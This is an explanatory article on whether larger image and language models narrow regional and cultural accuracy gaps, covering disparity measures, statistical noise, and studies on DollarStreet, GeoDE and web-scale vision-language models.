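# Does making AI models larger narrow cultural performance gaps between regions?

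## What the question means and how a regional gap is measured

AI models that answer questions or recognise objects in pictures work better for some parts of the world than for others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The usual explanation is that models learn mostly from Western sources. For much of the past decade, developers made models more capable chiefly by building bigger ones and training them on more data. Bigger models tend to answer more questions correctly about every region, but the worst-served regions could still gain only at the same pace as the others, or more slowly.

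Researchers have tested whether larger image and language models have smaller cultural performance gaps between regions. Their conclusions conflict, partly about how models behave and partly because of how the gap is calculated. The same scores can show a shrinking gap by one measure and a growing gap by another.

### Size, data and compute

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and *model size* means the number of parameters. Model names often include this number. For example, Llama 3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters and Llama 3.1-70B has about seventy billion. These two models belong to the same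 *model family*, meaning that one developer (here, Meta) built them in the same generation and to the same design, but in different sizes.

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, when developers train them on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. These *pretraining data* determine which facts a model can learn. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text, make up a small share of the data, as do places that few people write about or photograph online. The amount of compute used in training, meaning calculations on specialised chips, depends on both the size of the model and the quantity of data.

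People use "scale" to mean model size, data or compute, and the three usually rise together, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 differ in size, data and training methods, so comparing them cannot show that size caused an improvement. Comparing models within the same family isolates size better, though not always completely, because developers sometimes train the smaller models differently, for instance by having them imitate a larger model's outputs (distillation).

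A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. For size, a common form is

error(N) = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is the error that remains however large the model becomes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of trained models. If α is 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters keeps about 79% of the removable error, since 10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79. The curve normally describes an average over a whole test set, so even an excellent fit leaves the regional question open: two regions can each follow such a curve with different constants. Suppose that they differ only in A. Then the gap between them shrinks towards zero as N grows. If they differ in E, perhaps because the pretraining data lack the relevant facts about one of them, the gap settles at the difference between the two values of E, and no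 further increase in size removes it. Some researchers have fitted this kind of comparison directly, as *relative scaling laws*, which describe how the ratio of two groups' errors changes with scale.

### Cultural benchmarks and how they divide the world

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and in a cultural benchmark the questions concern life in particular places. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three different kinds. CulturalBench consists of multiple-choice questions of fact about 45 countries. In NormAd, the model judges whether behaviour in a scene from daily life would be acceptable in a given country. WorldValuesBench is about opinions, and the model must predict how people with certain demographic attributes answered the World Values Survey. Image benchmarks test whether a model can name the object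 in a photograph. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of household objects from around the globe, which the households had photographed and labelled themselves.

The meaning of "correct" varies somewhat among these. An object in a photograph, such as a stove, has a straightforward label, but a rule of etiquette holds only for most people in a country on most occasions. People give a range of answers to a survey question, so a sensible score has to reward closeness to the distribution of those answers. Some critics go further and doubt that any single metric can fit all communities.

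Every benchmark also needs a rule for deciding which region a question belongs to. A photograph is assigned to the region where the household lives. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of social norms, takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site that describes customs country by country. The most common rule is to go by language. The survey *CultureMINE* (2026) found that 72.8% of the papers it covered used language as their main stand-in for culture, while 22.2% used a country or geographic region.

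Some widely shared languages are poor stand-ins for region. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) point out in *INCLUDE-2.0* that countries with different laws and institutions share Spanish, Arabic, English, French or Portuguese. A question in Spanish about the voting age or the speed limit has no definite answer unless it names the country. Their benchmark of exam questions therefore records both country and language. Country is also a crude unit, since most countries contain several cultures. The choice of topics matters too. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark may look cross-cultural while covering only a small part of culture, such as trivia or questionnaires about national values.

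The number of regions also affects the result. One of the photograph collections that Richards and colleagues used covers 54 countries but groups them into four regions, whereas *CultureForest* scores 53 countries and regions separately. Averaging over a dozen countries hides the lowest-scoring ones, so the same model would probably show a smaller gap between four broad regions than between 53 narrow ones. This alone makes gaps from different benchmarks hard to compare, but comparing model sizes on the same benchmark avoids the problem.

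### Improving, catching up and reaching parity

Suppose a small model answers 80% of questions correctly for its best region and 40% for its worst. A larger model from the same family might score 90% and 50%, so both regions improve but the gap stays at 40 points. Or it might score 85% and 60%, so the worst region improves more and the gap narrows to 25 points, which is still wide. Parity would mean equal scores, such as 88% for both.

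Evidence that larger models improve generally is much easier to find than evidence that lower-scoring regions are catching up. Even evidence of catching up does not show that the regions will reach parity, because the gap could stop shrinking at, say, 20 points.

A gap can shrink because the best region's score falls. If two regions go from 80% and 40% to 60% and 38%, the gap drops from 40 points to 22, though both regions do worse. A gap can also be small because the model performs badly everywhere. In *DEPART*, a study of differences between languages, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) complain that many of the usual statistics ignore the overall level of performance, so a uniformly weak model and a uniformly strong one both come out as "perfect parity". A gap is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the average or the worst score.

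### Five measures

Let p_r be the share of questions a model answers correctly for region r, and let p̄ be the mean of these shares over all R regions. Let A be a better-served region and B a worse-served one.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Max-min gap | max p_r − min p_r |
| Standard deviation across regions | √[ Σ (p_r − p̄)² / (R − 1) ] |
| Worst-region accuracy | min p_r |
| Error ratio | (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A) |
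| Difference in log-odds | ln[p_A / (1 − p_A)] − ln[p_B / (1 − p_B)] |

The *max-min gap* is the most popular of these. Richards and colleagues call it geographic disparity and define it as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions. It is easy to explain, but it depends on only two regions. With 53 regions, the accuracies of the other 51 could become more similar or more different without changing the gap. The two regions at the extremes may also change from one model size to the next, so a stable gap does not necessarily mean that the same people stay behind.

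The standard deviation uses every region, but a few strong performers can raise it as much as a few neglected regions can. Some researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, or compute the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that such relative indices can make large differences look small. Even the model with the lowest Gini coefficient had an average max-min gap of roughly a third of its mean score.

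*Worst-region accuracy* is the share of correct answers for the region where the model does worst. It matters most directly to users in that region, and making the model worse elsewhere doesn't improve it. But it doesn't measure the gap between regions, so it can rise while the worst region falls further behind the others.

The error ratio compares how often the model fails in each region. If it is wrong on 10% of questions for region A and 30% for region B, the ratio is 3. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so they are 0 at 50% accuracy, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%, because it requires cutting the ratio of wrong to right answers elevenfold rather than ninefold. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering correctly equal its ability minus the difficulty of the question.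 If a larger model has more ability, and the extra ability is the same everywhere, then the log-odds for every region rise by the same amount and the differences between them don't change. A change in those differences would then indicate that size has helped one region more than another, beyond the general improvement.

### One set of scores, three stories

In an invented example, a model family comes in four sizes. Region A's log-odds rise from −2 to 0, 2 and 4 as the models grow, and region B's are always 1.5 lower.

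| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, region A | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Log-odds, region B | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct, region A | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Correct, region B | 3% | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| Max-min gap (points) | 9 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Error ratio, B to A | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The max-min gap between the two regions first widens sharply and then nearly closes. The standard deviation follows the same course because, with only two regions, it equals the gap divided by √2. By the error ratio, region B falls further behind at every step. Its users start with about as many wrong answers as those in region A and end with more than four times as many. The gap in log-odds does not change. Worst-region accuracy rises from 3% to 92%.

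The apparent effect of model size on the gap depends on which models are compared. The gap more than triples from the smallest model to the second smallest, but nearly closes from the second largest to the largest.

The max-min gap rises and falls because of *floor and ceiling effects*, the shrinking of gaps when all scores lie near the bottom or top of the scale. Region A can't be far ahead when it has few correct answers, and region B can't be far behind when it makes few errors. If the two regions stay 1.5 apart in log-odds, the gap is widest, at almost 36 points, when their scores are equally far above and below 50%.

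Public health researchers encountered this problem long before language models were evaluated. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared poorer and richer groups in 43 low- and middle-income countries. Differences in percentage points tended to be small where overall coverage of a health service was very low or very high, and large in between, partly because overall coverage mathematically limits the gap. If half of a population is poor and half is rich, the two halves can differ by at most 20 points when 90% of people overall get a vaccine, but by up to 100 points when 50% do. (The limit is looser with many regions, since one region can be far below a high average.) In Bangladesh, where professionals attended 8% of births, the gap in attendance between rich and poor was 17 points; in India it was 48. Houweling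 and colleagues do not treat Bangladesh's smaller gap as evidence of greater equality, because the gap could hardly have been large at 8% coverage.

Ratios can also mislead, because the result depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times more likely than rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to give birth with one. In the invented example, the ratio of B's errors to A's rises from 1.1 to 4.2, while the ratio of A's correct answers to B's falls from 4.1 to less than 1.1.

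The floor effect appears in real language model results. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, found a gap of almost 50 points between GPT-4o's best and worst languages. Only models with low overall scores had small gaps. On an intermediate-difficulty version of the *CultureForest* test, the small model Phi-3.5-mini averaged 0.47% with a max-min gap of 3.57 points, while GPT-5.2 averaged 53.25% with a gap of 46.45 points. Ranking the two by gap alone would favor Phi-3.5-mini, even though it gets almost everything wrong. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures a different gap, between the accuracy researchers can read off a model's internal probabilities and its accuracy when they ask it the question in words. Larger models nearly closed this gap for the best-resourced languages, from 0.228 to 0.038. For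 low-resource languages it stayed flat, at 0.035 and 0.047, because accuracy there was already close to chance, which left little room for a gap.

Log-odds can also mislead when models can guess. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. If the models in the invented example guess at random whenever they do not know the answer, the smallest scores 34% for region A and 27% for region B, a difference of only 0.3 in log-odds. The largest scores 99% and 94%, and the difference is back to almost 1.5. An analyst who did not correct for guessing would conclude that increasing model size had put region B further behind, although the gap in knowledge had not changed.

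Each measure can be right, depending on the question. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) shows that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when the rates in both groups rise or fall together. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on maternal and child health, argues that the two are complementary rather than inconsistent. Percentage points best show how many extra wrong answers people in region B receive. The error ratio may be more informative for a medical or legal service where errors are rare but each does serious harm. Log-odds are suited to testing whether size favours one region beyond its general benefit, provided that the simple picture of ability and difficulty is roughly right. Houweling and colleagues advise reading any measure alongside the overall level, and preferably comparing cases where that level is similar. A claim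 that holds on several measures deserves more trust than one that depends on a single measure.

### How noise produces a gap

So far the scores have been exact, but a real score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 50% in each of 53 regions, so that there is no regional gap whatsoever, and that the benchmark has 100 questions per region. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the truth, is

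√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. Some regions will come out at 45% or 55%, and with 53 draws a few will land much further out. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation*, tabulate how far apart the highest and lowest of n draws from a normal distribution lie on average. For 50 draws the distance is 4.498 standard deviations, and their formula for larger samples gives about 4.53 for 53 draws. Multiplied by 5 points, that is an expected max-min gap of between 22 and 23 points, produced entirely by chance.

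The gap expected from chance depends heavily on the number of regions. With four regions and the same 100 questions each, it would be about 10 points. Asking more questions reduces it slowly, and halving the 22 points expected with 53 regions takes 400 questions per region. The chance gap also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. If true accuracy is 90% in all 53 regions, the standard error is 3 points and the expected gap is roughly 14. A family of models that improved from 50% to 90% in every region at once would therefore seem to narrow the regional gap, even though its true accuracy was always equal across regions.

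Nor is the problem peculiar to the max-min gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six statistics for differences between groups, including the max-min gap, the ratio of highest to lowest score and the variance. All of them overstate the true differences on average. For the variance (the square of the standard deviation) the excess has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

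Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance estimates how much regions differ beyond sampling noise. GPT-5.2's scores on the intermediate version of *CultureForest* had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across regions. If that version's 5,378 questions are spread evenly, each region has about 101, and each regional score has a standard error of about 5 points. The correction gives 9.3² − 5² ≈ 62, or a standard deviation of almost 8 points, so most of the spread is real. On the easy version, where the model averaged 92%, the gap between the highest and lowest regional scores was 14.8 points, and noise alone would produce a gap of around 12.

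A common way to put an uncertainty interval around such a statistic is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random from the existing set, with repetition, and recomputes the statistic each time. Each redraw adds noise to the noise already in the scores, which pushes the whole interval upwards. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero. When they corrected for both sources of noise, the intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. They also applied both methods to a model that predicts income from census data. The ordinary intervals indicated that the model's rate of correctly identifying high earners differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals could not rule out that there was no difference.

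Even the confidence interval for a single region can be misleading. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the textbook formula, which relies on a normal approximation, on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many cultural benchmarks have fewer than that per region. Questions that share a topic or passage provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and asking the same question several times adds little. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing model scores, cites work in which standard errors that allowed for such repetition were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

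Evidence suggests that regional gaps are real. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested whether seven models agreed on which languages were easy and which were hard. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement, and the median over the benchmarks was about 0.75. Random errors in individual models' answers could not produce that much agreement. But all seven models took the same tests, so if the questions for one language happened to be harder than the rest, every model would do badly on it. Using translations of the same questions mostly avoids this problem, but it remains for questions about local culture, which differ from place to place by design.

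### What a sound test needs

To isolate the effect of model size, a researcher should compare several sizes within one family, so that the design stays the same and the pretraining data differ as little as possible. Two sizes are not enough because, as the invented example shows, two points on a curve that rises and then falls can suggest either a rise or a fall. It also helps if at least some of the models score in the middle of the range, away from the floor and ceiling.

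The comparison also needs an uncertainty interval for the *change* in the gap. This change, between two regions and from one model size to another, depends on four scores. With 100 questions per region and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the change would be √(4 × 5²) = 10 points, and a narrowing of less than about 20 points would be hard to tell from no narrowing. In practice both models answer the same questions, so they share some of the error and the actual standard error is lower. A related mistake is to choose the small model's worst region and track only that region in the large model. Part of its low score was probably bad luck, so it can appear to catch up even if the true gap hasn't changed.

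A regression can use all regions and sizes at once. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · log N + c_r + d_r · log N

where b is the general benefit of size, c_r is the head start or handicap of region r, and d_r is the *size-by-region interaction*, the extra benefit that region r gets from size. In the invented example b is positive and d_r is zero for both regions. Catching up would appear as a positive d_r for the regions with the lowest c_r, with an interval that excludes zero. An interval that includes zero does not prove that the gap is constant. It may only mean that the benchmark is too small to tell.

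Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, but they test school mathematics rather than culture. They wrote templates for 100 word problems in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each in every language, for a total of 30,000 questions. The underlying problems are the same in every language. The answers are numbers, so blind guessing rarely succeeds. They tested several model families, with several sizes from each. Their regression accounts for differences between families, individual models, languages and templates, so it does not treat models from the same family as independent evidence.

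The study estimated a language's resources from the number of its pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An increase of one standard deviation in this number (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with an advantage of 0.77 in log-odds, and each additional standard deviation of model size reduced that advantage by 0.27. The gap between high- and low-resource languages therefore narrowed as models grew, as measured on a scale that floor and ceiling effects distort less than percentage points. However, increasing model size did little or nothing to reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs greatly from that of English.

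This may not carry over well to culture. A model that has learned arithmetic from English text can use it in Marathi once it understands the question, but a fact about local life in Maharashtra has to come from the pretraining data. Cultural questions are also harder to match across regions. No question about Ethiopian holidays is the exact equivalent of one about American holidays, so the term c_r in a cultural benchmark mixes what the model knows about a region with how hard that region's questions are. This affects the interaction term less, because every model in the family answers the same questions.

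## Household objects photographed on different continents

Photographs of household objects provided some of the earliest evidence of regional gaps. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services (including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's) and one model built from public data. They counted a system as correct if any of its top five guesses matched the object. On average, accuracy was about 15 points higher for pictures from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Accuracy was also about 10 points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. One service labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, cheese and bread.

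DeVries and colleagues blamed the gap on training data. Three popular image collections contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations, and most such collections began with English search terms. But their test of six systems could not show whether the gap would shrink as models improved. Richards and colleagues studied that question in 2023 with 98 models. The version published in 2024, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, has the same main results and several extra checks.

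### Two collections of photographs

One of the study's two datasets, DollarStreet, has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, which the study groups into Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. DollarStreet began as a project to show how people live at different income levels, and it records each household's monthly income, which ranges from $27 to almost $20,000 according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023). Professional and volunteer photographers visited the households to take the pictures, though Richards and colleagues mistakenly write that the households took their own.

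For the newer dataset, *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object with their phones. They collected about 61,000 pictures, spread evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. Each picture had to show one well-lit object with nothing in front of it, filling at least a quarter of the frame.

Most of the 98 models had learned to sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs that has been the field's standard test since 2010. These models can answer only with an ImageNet category, so someone has to match each DollarStreet label to one. Some matches are awkward. The right answer for "washing clothes" is "washing machine", for "doing dishes" it is "dishwasher", and for "source of cool" it is "electric fan". If a family washes its clothes in a tub,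 a model that recognises the tub gets no credit.

The CLIP models in the study avoid this problem. CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced, learns from captioned pictures and can choose among any labels it is given, so Richards and colleagues let these models use the datasets' own labels. Even those labels can be odd, since DeVries and colleagues noticed that objects labelled "refrigerators" in poorer homes may be pots and pans for keeping things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) has since relabelled 270 DollarStreet topics by what the objects are for.

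### Europe gains faster than Africa

Richards and colleagues first compared how quickly models improved on different benchmarks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a benchmark against its accuracy on ImageNet and measured the slope. Each extra point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of 0.53 points on DollarStreet, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 points on benchmarks derived from ImageNet, such as sketches of the same objects or photographs from unusual angles. Overall, models improved about 2.5 times as fast on the ImageNet-based benchmarks as on the geographic ones.

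They measured disparity by the max-min gap, which on both datasets was accuracy for Europe minus accuracy for Africa. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The gap more than tripled, from 5.4 points at the weak end of the range of models to 19.1 points at the strong end.

Most of that growth took place among weak models. ResNets, image-recognition networks that have been in use for a decade, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5. Its DollarStreet gap was therefore 2.5 points larger than the ResNet average, an increase far smaller than a tripling.

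The small gap at the weak end could be a floor effect. Average accuracy on DollarStreet rose by about 19 points over the whole range of models. Two invented sets of scores both fit that rise and the two reported gaps:

| | Weakest model: Europe, Africa | Best model: Europe, Africa | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | 8.7%, 3.3% | 34.6%, 15.5% | 1.03, then 1.06 |
| Higher start | 33.7%, 28.3% | 59.6%, 40.5% | 0.25, then 0.77 |

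In both rows, Europe gains about 26 points and Africa about 12, and the gap between them triples. In the row with the lower starting scores, the gap in log-odds barely changes, so the tripling is purely a floor effect. In the row with the higher starting scores, the gap also triples in log-odds, so Europe's advantage really is larger with the stronger model.

In the study's tables, one vision transformer (ViT, a newer network design) averaged only 23.5% on DollarStreet when it had to answer in ImageNet categories, while a CLIP model scored between 45% and 61% on subsets of the same collection. The two kinds of model answered with different labels, so some of the apparent progress may come from the scoring. The "tripled" figure is therefore weak evidence that better models treat regions less equally. There is much stronger evidence that they have not closed the gap, which was still 17 points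 for the best CLIP model.

### Model size on its own

The 98 models differ in design, training data and method as well as size, so Richards and colleagues analysed scale separately. They compared disparity with the number of training images across all models, and with the number of parameters across the CLIP models. Neither more data nor larger models reduced disparity on either dataset. On average it rose slightly, but the error bars were too wide to confirm a trend.

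The paper concludes that scaling alone is not enough. That is reasonable given such large gaps, but the analysis could have missed a modest narrowing. The CLIP models were trained on five different sets of images, so they varied in more than size. They were also small by current standards, and the paper describes its largest models only as having more than 100 million parameters.

A cleaner comparison had appeared a year earlier. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), Goyal, Duval and colleagues trained a family of models called SEER on a billion random public Instagram pictures. Two of the models had the same training images and method, but one was much larger, with 10 billion parameters. The researchers then briefly trained both in the same way to name objects and tested them on DollarStreet, counting an answer as correct if the right name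 was among the model's top five predictions. They ran the same test on a conventional model that was trained on ImageNet and was the same size as the smaller SEER model. *DINOv2* (2023) later used the same procedure for a model trained on 142 million selected images. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Africa | Europe | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Difference in log-odds |
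|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, ImageNet | 54.2% | 76.2% | 22.0 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| SEER, smaller | 66.0% | 84.6% | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.04 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 | 2.5 | 1.12 |

The two SEER rows isolate model size better than anything in Richards and colleagues' study. With the larger model, accuracy rose by a point for Europe and did not rise for Africa. The gap widened slightly on all three measures. The change is too small to prove that size does harm, particularly because the 16,000 pictures in this version of DollarStreet come from just 289 households, according to *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which set out the test procedure. Still, if greater size strongly tended to help the worst-served region, some sign of it should have appeared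 here.

The rest of the table is a real case of measures that disagree. Goyal and colleagues present SEER as fairer than the conventional model, since accuracy rose by 21% of its earlier value for Africa and by 11% for Europe. The gap in points did shrink, from 22.0 to 18.6, and it was smaller again for DINOv2. But the difference in log-odds did not fall at any step. African households began with 1.9 times as many errors as European ones and ended with 2.5 times as many. On this reading, the newer models are better for everyone and the narrower gap in points is a ceiling effect. (The DINOv2 paper's text puts the drop from Europe to Africa at 25.7%, but its own table gives 15.7 points.)

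Other work on image models mostly agrees that general progress does not close these gaps. *GeoNet*, a benchmark for adapting models between regions, found that large-scale pretraining did not make them geographically robust. *STAMP* (2026), a method for predicting how well a model will handle unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 DollarStreet pictures. The models it rated highest did better for every income group, but gained more points on richer households. *GeoDiv* (2026) compared four image generators on 16 countries and found a related problem, with less variety of objects and backgrounds in the newer models. None of these comparisons varies model size alone, whereas *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports results on DollarStreet and GeoDE for several model sizes and amounts of data.

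### Why GeoDE shows a smaller gap

On GeoDE, Richards and colleagues found that accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, and stronger models did not have clearly larger or smaller gaps between regions. This is an important exception to the DollarStreet result, probably in large part because the two datasets were collected differently.

GeoDE is easier, partly because its categories are broad. One category can match up to 25 ImageNet categories, so a model that calls a pickup truck a minivan still gets credit for recognising a car. Contributors also had to photograph objects in good light and in full view, which removes some of the difficulty. Richards and colleagues cite earlier work in which texture, lighting and partly hidden objects were among the factors most strongly linked to regional disparities.

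GeoDE and DollarStreet also drew on different people. GeoDE's contributors were internet users, mostly from three or four countries per region, and the main African countries were Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. DollarStreet's photographers sought out very poor households, which are unevenly spread across regions. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that DollarStreet has 2,141 pictures from low-income homes in Africa and none from low-income homes in Europe. For high-income homes, it has 280 from Africa and 1,455 from Europe.

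Comparing Europe with Africa on DollarStreet therefore partly means comparing rich homes with poor ones. In the published version of their study, Richards and colleagues tested one CLIP model on European and African households within the same quarter of the income range. The gap was 6.6 points in one quarter and 8.7 in another, so region matters even at similar incomes. But both figures are about half, or less, of the best CLIP model's 17.0-point gap across all incomes. In the SEER tests, the largest model's gap between high- and low-income homes was 26.9 points, wider than its gap between Europe and Africa. It is debatable how far any of these gaps are *cultural*, since a home without a bathroom keeps its toothbrushes somewhere else because of money, not custom.

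The steady gap on GeoDE also looks less reassuring on other measures. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP and a model that had learned the object names from ImageNet. The ImageNet model scored 69.9% for Europe and 62.7% for Africa, while CLIP scored 85.8% and 78.7%. The gap was about 7 points both times, but it was larger relative to CLIP's much lower error rate. The error rate for African pictures was 1.2 times the European rate with the ImageNet model and 1.5 times with CLIP, and the difference in log-odds rose from 0.32 to 0.49.

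Averages over all objects also hide wide regional differences for some of them. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. To test whether chance could produce such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided the pictures of each object into six groups, 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, CLIP's accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range that chance would usually produce.

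### Retraining the last layer

If size does not close the gap, better training data might. Richards and colleagues tested this idea in a way that takes little compute. They took the vision transformer that had averaged 23.5% on DollarStreet and retrained only its last layer on DollarStreet pictures. This layer turns the model's internal description of a picture into a label.

| | Before | After |
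|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet, average accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| DollarStreet, gap (points) | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| GeoDE, average accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE, gap (points) | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The DollarStreet gap fell by about two thirds. A ceiling effect does not explain the drop, because the difference in log-odds also fell, from about 1.0 to 0.3, assuming Europe and Africa lie equally far above and below the average. By contrast, five standard techniques for making models more robust, such as training on distorted or blended pictures, changed the gap by less than 2 points in either direction.

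Retraining only the last layer doesn't change the visual features a model extracts, so the model must already have contained most of what it needed to recognise objects in African homes. It lacked the right link between that information and the labels. This weakens the case that under-served regions need a bigger model. Part of the original gap also came from how labels were matched rather than from vision. A retrained model no longer has to label a washtub as a washing machine, and the jump in accuracy from 23.5% to 76.8% suggests that label matching had greatly lowered the original score.

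The result for GeoDE is less certain. In a further experiment, Richards and colleagues varied the number of DollarStreet pictures used for retraining. The DollarStreet gap fell to 9.2 points with 5% of the pictures and to 1.8 with all of them. But the GeoDE gap with all of them was 4.3 points, close to where it had started, although the main experiment had put it at 1.6. Both experiments show that retraining on a collection narrows the gap on that collection, but their results conflict on whether the benefit carries over to another one.

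Ramaswamy and colleagues had tried something similar with GeoDE itself. They replaced more than three quarters of an ImageNet training set with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total number the same, and retrained the last layer of a different model. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe. That cut the gap from 7.2 points to 3.3, but the difference in log-odds stayed at 0.32. African users would notice the improvement, but measured in log-odds it was no larger than Europe's.

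Another experiment in the published version of Richards and colleagues' study provides the most direct evidence that the mix of data matters. They retrained a vision transformer on DollarStreet samples of equal size but varied the share of pictures from Europe and the Americas between 50% and 100%. The performance gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled as that share rose. Because the model and the number of pictures stayed the same, neither model size nor the amount of data can explain the change.

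DINOv2 may show the same effect at the pretraining stage. Its developers selected its training images instead of using unfiltered images from the web, and a version with just 86 million parameters had the smallest GeoDE gap of all 98 models, at 2.46 points. Richards and colleagues treat this as a sign that careful selection can narrow the gap where size has not. But DINOv2 also learns by a different method from most of the other models, and its gap on DollarStreet remained large.

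## Image models trained on up to 100 billion examples

Most of the image models in the previous section differed in size, training data and method all at once. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied model size and the amount of data separately in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models of three sizes on three amounts of data and published scores for all nine combinations by income group, world region and language.

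### Nine models

Each training example pairs a picture from a public web page with the page's title and the description that the web author attached to the picture. Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion of these pairs, ten times as many as in the largest dataset previously reported, and named the collection WebLI-100B. They removed harmful images and personal information but kept everything else, in every language. They used random samples of 1% and 10% as the smaller datasets, so the mix of regions and languages is practically the same in all three.

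The models are SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP. Each has an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder that does the same for text. Training moves the two lists closer together if the picture and text match, and further apart if they don't. To name an object, the trained model picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The models come in three sizes, B (base), L (large) and H (huge). H's image encoder has about 600 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as B's.

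Every model trained on 100 billion pairs, counting repeats. Training went through the smallest dataset, which had 1 billion pairs, 100 times and the largest only once. For a given model size, the three runs therefore used the same compute and differed only in the number of distinct pairs. Comparisons between model sizes are less controlled because a larger model needs more compute for each pair.

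### Locating pictures and naming objects

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made little difference on the usual Western-centred benchmarks. For the H model, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the error in finding the right caption rose from 42.0% to 42.5%. The change across all the Western-centred benchmarks was not statistically significant (p = 0.9), but the improvement on six culture-related tests was significant (p = 0.002).

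Three of those six tests measure how well the model can tell where a photograph was taken. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *No Filter* (2024). They keep the image encoder fixed and train a simple classifier on a few photographs per country, to see whether the encoder has learned what distinguishes one country's homes and streets from another's. With ten times as much data, the L model's accuracy in locating Dollar Street pictures rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The other three tests measure how well the model can name household objects in Dollar Street and GeoDE, or famous landmarks.

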